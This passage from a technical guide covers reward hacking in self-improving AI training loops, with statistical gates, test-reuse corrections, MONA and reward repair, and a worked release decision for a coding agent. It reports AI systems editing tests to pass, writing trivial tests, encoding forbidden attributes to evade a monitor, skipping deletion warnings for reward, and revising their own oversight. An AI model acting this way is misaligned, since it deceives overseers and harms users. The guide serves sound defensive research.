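1. Write down the goal and the forbidden changes. For the coding agent, the goal is correct code that the developer can maintain. Forbidden changes might include deleting files without a warning and editing a test to make it pass. Each one needs its own measure, or the loop can break the rule without anyone noticing.
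2. Divide the test tasks before the loop starts. The loop trains on one set, the gate uses another, and a third stays closed until a release decision. Keep all the tasks from one codebase in the same set, since they may share a shortcut.
3. Set the gates as numbers: the smallest gain worth a release, and the largest loss the team will accept on each protected measure.
4. Have experts audit a random sample of outputs without knowing which version wrote them. They should also read the highest-scoring outputs, where reward hacking is easiest to find.
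5. Compare the candidate with the original version as well as the previous one, on the same tasks and with the same computing budget.
6. Keep a way back. Store the weights, scaffold, memory, reward model and test code of each released version where the agent cannot change them, and practise restoring one.

Restoring the weights alone may not remove a fault, because an agent's notes and tools can carry it into later versions. Pu and colleagues also warn that a system able to revise its own auditing or rollback procedures can undermine human oversight. The speed of a rollback matters too. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o, and Cursor, at its fastest pace, could release four more versions in that time.

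The comparison needs equal computing budgets because extra attempts alone can raise a score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, to test a loop that rewrites an agent's scaffold. When the loop had no unit tests to learn from, three models averaged 68.2 per cent with the original scaffold and 67.4 per cent with the rewritten one. Giving the original agent five attempts and having it choose one scored 72.3 per cent. With so few tasks, gaps of a few points are uncertain. Rewriting did help on the long, unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where a scaffold tailored to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80 per cent.

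### How many outputs to check

If experts audit 300 random outputs and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. A system with failure rate f passes such an audit with probability (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when f is 0.99 per cent. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n for n outputs with no failures, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 such outputs. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

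For an agent that makes 100,000 edits a week, a 1 per cent failure rate means 1,000 bad edits. That may be tolerable for untidy formatting but not for deleted files. The calculation assumes that the experts notice every failure. If they notice only 70 per cent, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 to 1.4 per cent. For rare but serious failures, the team should write tasks that are likely to cause them, such as requests to clean up a folder that contains unsaved work. If the experts then find no failures, the resulting limit applies only to requests of that kind, not to ordinary use.

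Comparisons between versions need larger samples. Suppose the team wants to know whether experts' preference for the new version has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall (80 per cent power), it needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55))² / 0.05²

or about 780 comparisons. Detecting a fall to 49 per cent takes about 19,600, which no team will collect every round. But if each version loses to the one before it by 51 to 49, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the version after ten rounds a win rate of only 40 per cent against the original. About 190 comparisons are enough to detect that, so comparing with the original is cheaper as well as safer.

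*When Better Gets Worse* (2026) proposes using a limited number of realistic tests where the results are most likely to change which version the team picks. A candidate that scores far above or below the acceptance threshold in quick tests needs fewer realistic tests than one close to it.

### Why a reused test misleads

Suppose 20 versions of an agent each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and take the same 400-question test. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 54.7 per cent but would score about 50 per cent on new questions.

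Versions from one loop usually get many of the same questions right, which reduces the error. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's advantage is about 2.3 points, which is still larger than many real improvements.

The simplest remedy is to stop the search, freeze a shortlist and test the winner on new questions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe a version for teams with few questions to spare. They set aside a pool of questions that the search never used and split it repeatedly. In each split, they use one part to weight the shortlisted candidates and the other to measure performance, then average the results across splits. This average estimates how well the whole selection rule performs, including its tendency to pick candidates that scored well by chance.

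A loop that runs for hundreds of rounds cannot stop to get new test questions each round. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a bet. The stake starts at 1, and the old and new versions answer the same questions. The stake grows by 50 per cent when only the new version is right and falls by 50 per cent when only the old one is right. The loop accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which eight straight wins would achieve. A version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks the stake.

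In ZayxShawn's experiments, small Qwen models used prompts that another model kept revising, and the gate reused the same 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, the rule "keep it if the score went up" accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of these were false. The betting gate accepted almost no changes. However, each setting had only five runs. The gate also tends to reject small gains, because at these stakes the total tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63 per cent of the questions on which the two versions differ. The 5 per cent limit applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could still produce up to ten false acceptances on average.

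### A gate that allows for reuse

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to limit the errors over a whole run. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and more rounds bring more chances of a mistake. Standard corrections for multiple tests account for both problems, but they assume the candidates do not depend on the test questions. When scores feed back into the loop, later candidates can be shaped to fit those questions.

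Their method, REUSE, tells the loop only which candidate it accepted, if any. The test can then influence later candidates only through this record of decisions, and by any given round there are only so many possible records. REUSE divides one error allowance, α, among all of them. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets an allowance of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

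where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place the p acceptances among the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates, δ is 0.0016 in the first round. In round 100, after three acceptances, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Such strictness makes small improvements harder to detect. The smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d × ln(2/δ)/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share on which the two versions get different results. With 2,000 questions and d = 0.1, this threshold rises from 2.7 points in the first round to 6.0 in round 100. Lowering it to 2.7 again in round 100 would take 10,000 questions.

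To test REUSE, the researchers had a small language model propose changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. An accepted change counted as a false acceptance if it did not raise accuracy on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows total false acceptances over 30 runs, and the other columns show averages per run.

| Rule for accepting a change | Questions | Acceptances per run | False acceptances | True gain in points |
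|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2,000 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 2,000 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Standard correction for 1,600 tests | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |
| Highest score | 10,000 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 10,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Standard correction for 1,600 tests | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 |
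| REUSE | 10,000 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 |

Keeping the highest score led to many false acceptances but gained as much accuracy as REUSE, so the mistakes did little harm on this task. On the smaller test, REUSE reached the same accuracy with a quarter as many changes, which is a stronger argument for it. People have to audit every useless change, and each one can still alter behaviour that the test doesn't measure. The evidence comes from one classification task, and Sun and colleagues have not yet tried the method on coding agents or model training.

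### Does reuse always cause overfitting?

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found less overfitting than the theory allows. Claude agents developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and reward modelling, repeatedly checking their scores on one validation set. A fresh agent then received the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 32 tokens, and could largely reproduce the result. A description that short has little room for details of particular validation examples, so the original gains were probably real.

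Agents told only whether each model had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents given full scores. A team can adopt this method with almost no extra work. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The short-note test caught all of these cases and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the legitimate ones.

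The danger depends on what feedback the loop receives and how strongly it optimizes for that feedback. Anthropic's automated researchers could submit one changed prediction at a time, which revealed individual answers. An agent that gets only one yes or no per round has far less information to exploit.

Even testing on unused questions can fail to reveal a shortcut that works across a whole benchmark, as it might if the correct file were always the newest one in the folder. *Bad Genius* (2026) examines this problem in OfficeQA Full, a question-answering benchmark, and recommends changing the test protocol as well as the questions. In the file example, the team would shuffle the file dates and see how much of the gain remained. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each training batch from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for several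 kinds of task. It then tests the agent on five other benchmarks.

### Penalties and early stopping

A gate can only reject a bad version. Other measures make bad versions less likely by limiting how far training pursues the proxy reward.

A KL penalty is easy to add, but Gao and colleagues found that it gave no more true reward than stopping earlier. It also works best when the reference model is already good, and can fail when the reference is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested related penalties in four simulations: pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small game about watering tomatoes. Each had a flawed reward and a mediocre reference policy. Even the best penalties did worse than repairing the reward, because staying close to a mediocre policy limits the result.

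Early stopping needs no change to the reward, but the team has to find the right moment to stop. In the weak-to-strong experiments, finding the peak required the true answers. Auditing ten checkpoints with 780 comparisons each would take 7,800 judgements, and picking the best of the ten would again favour a checkpoint that scored well by luck. The right length of training also differs between tasks. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained for longer on their repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually fell in the insulin simulation.

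### Ensembles and several rewards

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained with different random seeds or samples of labels. Suppose five models each give answer A a score of 4, while answer B gets 9, 9, 8, 2 and 2. B has the higher average, 6 to 4, but if the team uses each answer's lowest score, A wins 4 to 2. Using the lowest score discourages the policy from producing answers on which the models disagree, but it cannot correct a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers.

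One method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which pairs people should label. It matched reward repair on traffic control but was unstable in the tomato game, where small changes in the reward caused large changes in behaviour. The experiment did not test using the ensemble's lowest score as a reward.

Combining different rewards, such as helpfulness and safety, covers more of the goal. But in a weighted sum, a gain in one reward can offset a loss in another. Meta's chatbot broke safety rules more often when the team added a reward for hearts, despite a separate safety reward. Requiring a minimum level is stricter. For instance, a kept edit could earn its reward only if the agent also gave every required warning. The agent might still learn to meet the minimum in form only.

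### Fresh labels and reward repair

Labeling the current version's outputs can expose flaws that were absent from the reward model's training data, but labels are expensive, and it matters which outputs are compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a method that collected new comparisons between runs of the current policy. It failed to learn a good correction even from many labels. If both runs exploit the same flaw, choosing between them reveals little about it.

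Their own method, preference-based reward repair, compares the current policy's runs with those of a reference policy. It keeps the original reward and learns a correction:

repaired reward = original reward + correction

Suppose a traffic controller earns 10 points by blocking a slip road so that cars already on the motorway move faster, while the reference policy earns 6, but a person prefers the reference run. Either lowering the first score to 4 or raising the second to 12 would put the reference run ahead by 2. The method penalises corrections to the preferred run, so it tends to lower the rejected run's score instead. It also penalises corrections where the original reward already matched people's preferences. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

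After two rounds of repair, the method beat every alternative in three of the simulations and tied with the ensemble method on traffic. It often worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy. But simulated raters made the choices, using the true reward with random noise. A real rater who doesn't notice the blocked slip road would leave the flaw in place.

For the coding agent, the original version could serve as the reference. The team would then collect similar comparisons for repair and for the gate, but it must keep the two sets separate. Otherwise the gate would test the new version on judgements that had already shaped its reward.

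### Approving each step by its foreseen merit

An agent can also prepare a reward hack several steps in advance. Suppose it first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. A reviewer scores the tests for correctness but ignores how much they cover, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The code's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, which is 0.5 for the thorough tests and 1.0 for the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the first step with later rewards, so writing trivial tests earns 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, while writing thorough tests earns only 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4.

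Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. The forecast must not use the actual outcome. Both kinds of test now earn 0.9, so the agent gains nothing from trivial ones, and an overseer who cares about coverage can reward thorough tests directly.

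The researchers ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and a high measured reward, but poor results on held-out tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code. In another experiment, an agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. A monitor penalised any mention of it, but the ordinary agent learned to signal it through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality.

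The hack returned when the researchers based approval on an outcome, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. A coding loop has the same weakness if it credits every earlier step based on whether the developer kept the edit. MONA also does not prevent one-step hacks, such as code that stores the expected test results, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

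Good approval is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisits the MONA paper's third experiment, in which an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. In the originally released data, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of ordinary cases and never with MONA and a perfect overseer. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with the perfect one. These were small pilot runs, so longer training might close some of the gap.

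### Warning signs

Many problems show up between releases in figures that a team can track automatically. Each of these signs can also have a harmless cause, so the team should check it before changing the reward.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while blind audits stay flat | Reward hacking or over-optimisation | Read the highest-scoring outputs and collect new labels on them |
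| Answers suddenly get longer or shorter | The reward favours length, or the mix of tasks has changed | Compare answers of equal length to the same prompts |
| Refusals fall | Loss of safe behaviour, or fewer needless refusals | Count harmful and harmless requests separately |
| Refusals, questions or failed tool calls rise | The agent avoids tasks that could lower its score | Count every request in the reward, as Cursor did with broken calls |
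| Two judges disagree more often | The agent has found outputs that one of them misjudges | Have experts decide the disputed cases |
| The gate score rises but new tests don't | Overfitting to the gate | Replace the questions and limit feedback to yes or no |
| Correct solutions become more alike | Loss of variety | Count distinct solutions and add original human examples |
| The policy moves further from the original for smaller gains | Training is near or past its useful limit | Audit an earlier version and compare |

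An agent's review of its own work is a poor substitute for these checks, given how erratically self-critique performed in the coding experiments.

### A release decision

Suppose the coding agent has been through nine rounds and the team is considering version 10. All the figures in this example are invented. Each percentage comes from 800 comparisons by experts who didn't know which version was which.

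| Measure | Original | Version 9 | Version 10 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward per request | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.44 | None |
| Experts prefer it to the original | – | 58% | 59% | Lower limit above 50% |
| Experts prefer it to version 9 | – | – | 52.5% | Lower limit above 48% |
| Warns before deleting files (1,000 tasks) | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.5% | Rule out a loss of over 3 points since the original |
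| Serious faults in 300 random outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The proxy reward has risen by 16 per cent since version 9, and version 10 passes both expert comparisons. The 95 per cent interval for its win rate against version 9 is 49 to 56 per cent, so it is probably no worse but may be no better. The audit found no serious faults, which suggests that they occur in at most about 1 per cent of outputs.

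Version 10 fails because warnings have fallen by 3.5 points since the original, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.2, so the true loss could be more than 3 points. Version 9 passed because its loss was 1 point, with an upper limit of 2.4. A weaker gate that only required the observed fall since the previous version to stay under 3 points would have passed version 10, since that fall was 2.5 points.

If developers make 2,000 requests a week that involve deleting files, the original leaves out the warning in about 40 cases and version 10 in about 110. Someone could lose work in each of those 70 extra cases, and the benefit to developers is uncertain, so the team keeps version 9.

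The logs suggest that the fall happened because developers sometimes abandon a request when they see a warning. The agent then gets no reward, whereas an edit without a warning usually gets +1. More training on this reward would probably make the problem worse. The team therefore changes the software around the model so that every deletion requires confirmation, and no longer counts it against the agent when a developer abandons a request at that point.

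It also writes new deletion tasks for the next check, because it designed the repair after studying failures on the old ones. Simply testing version 10 again would be a mistake, because repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If a version that should fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The last decision is whether to keep the loop running. Between versions 9 and 10, the proxy reward rose sharply, but experts' preference for the new version over the original changed by only 1 point, well within the margin of error. The team pauses training, collects fresh expert labels on version 9's outputs, and updates the reward before restarting from that version. It also agrees in advance to stop training on this reward if the next candidate again raises the proxy reward without a clear gain in the expert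 comparisons.
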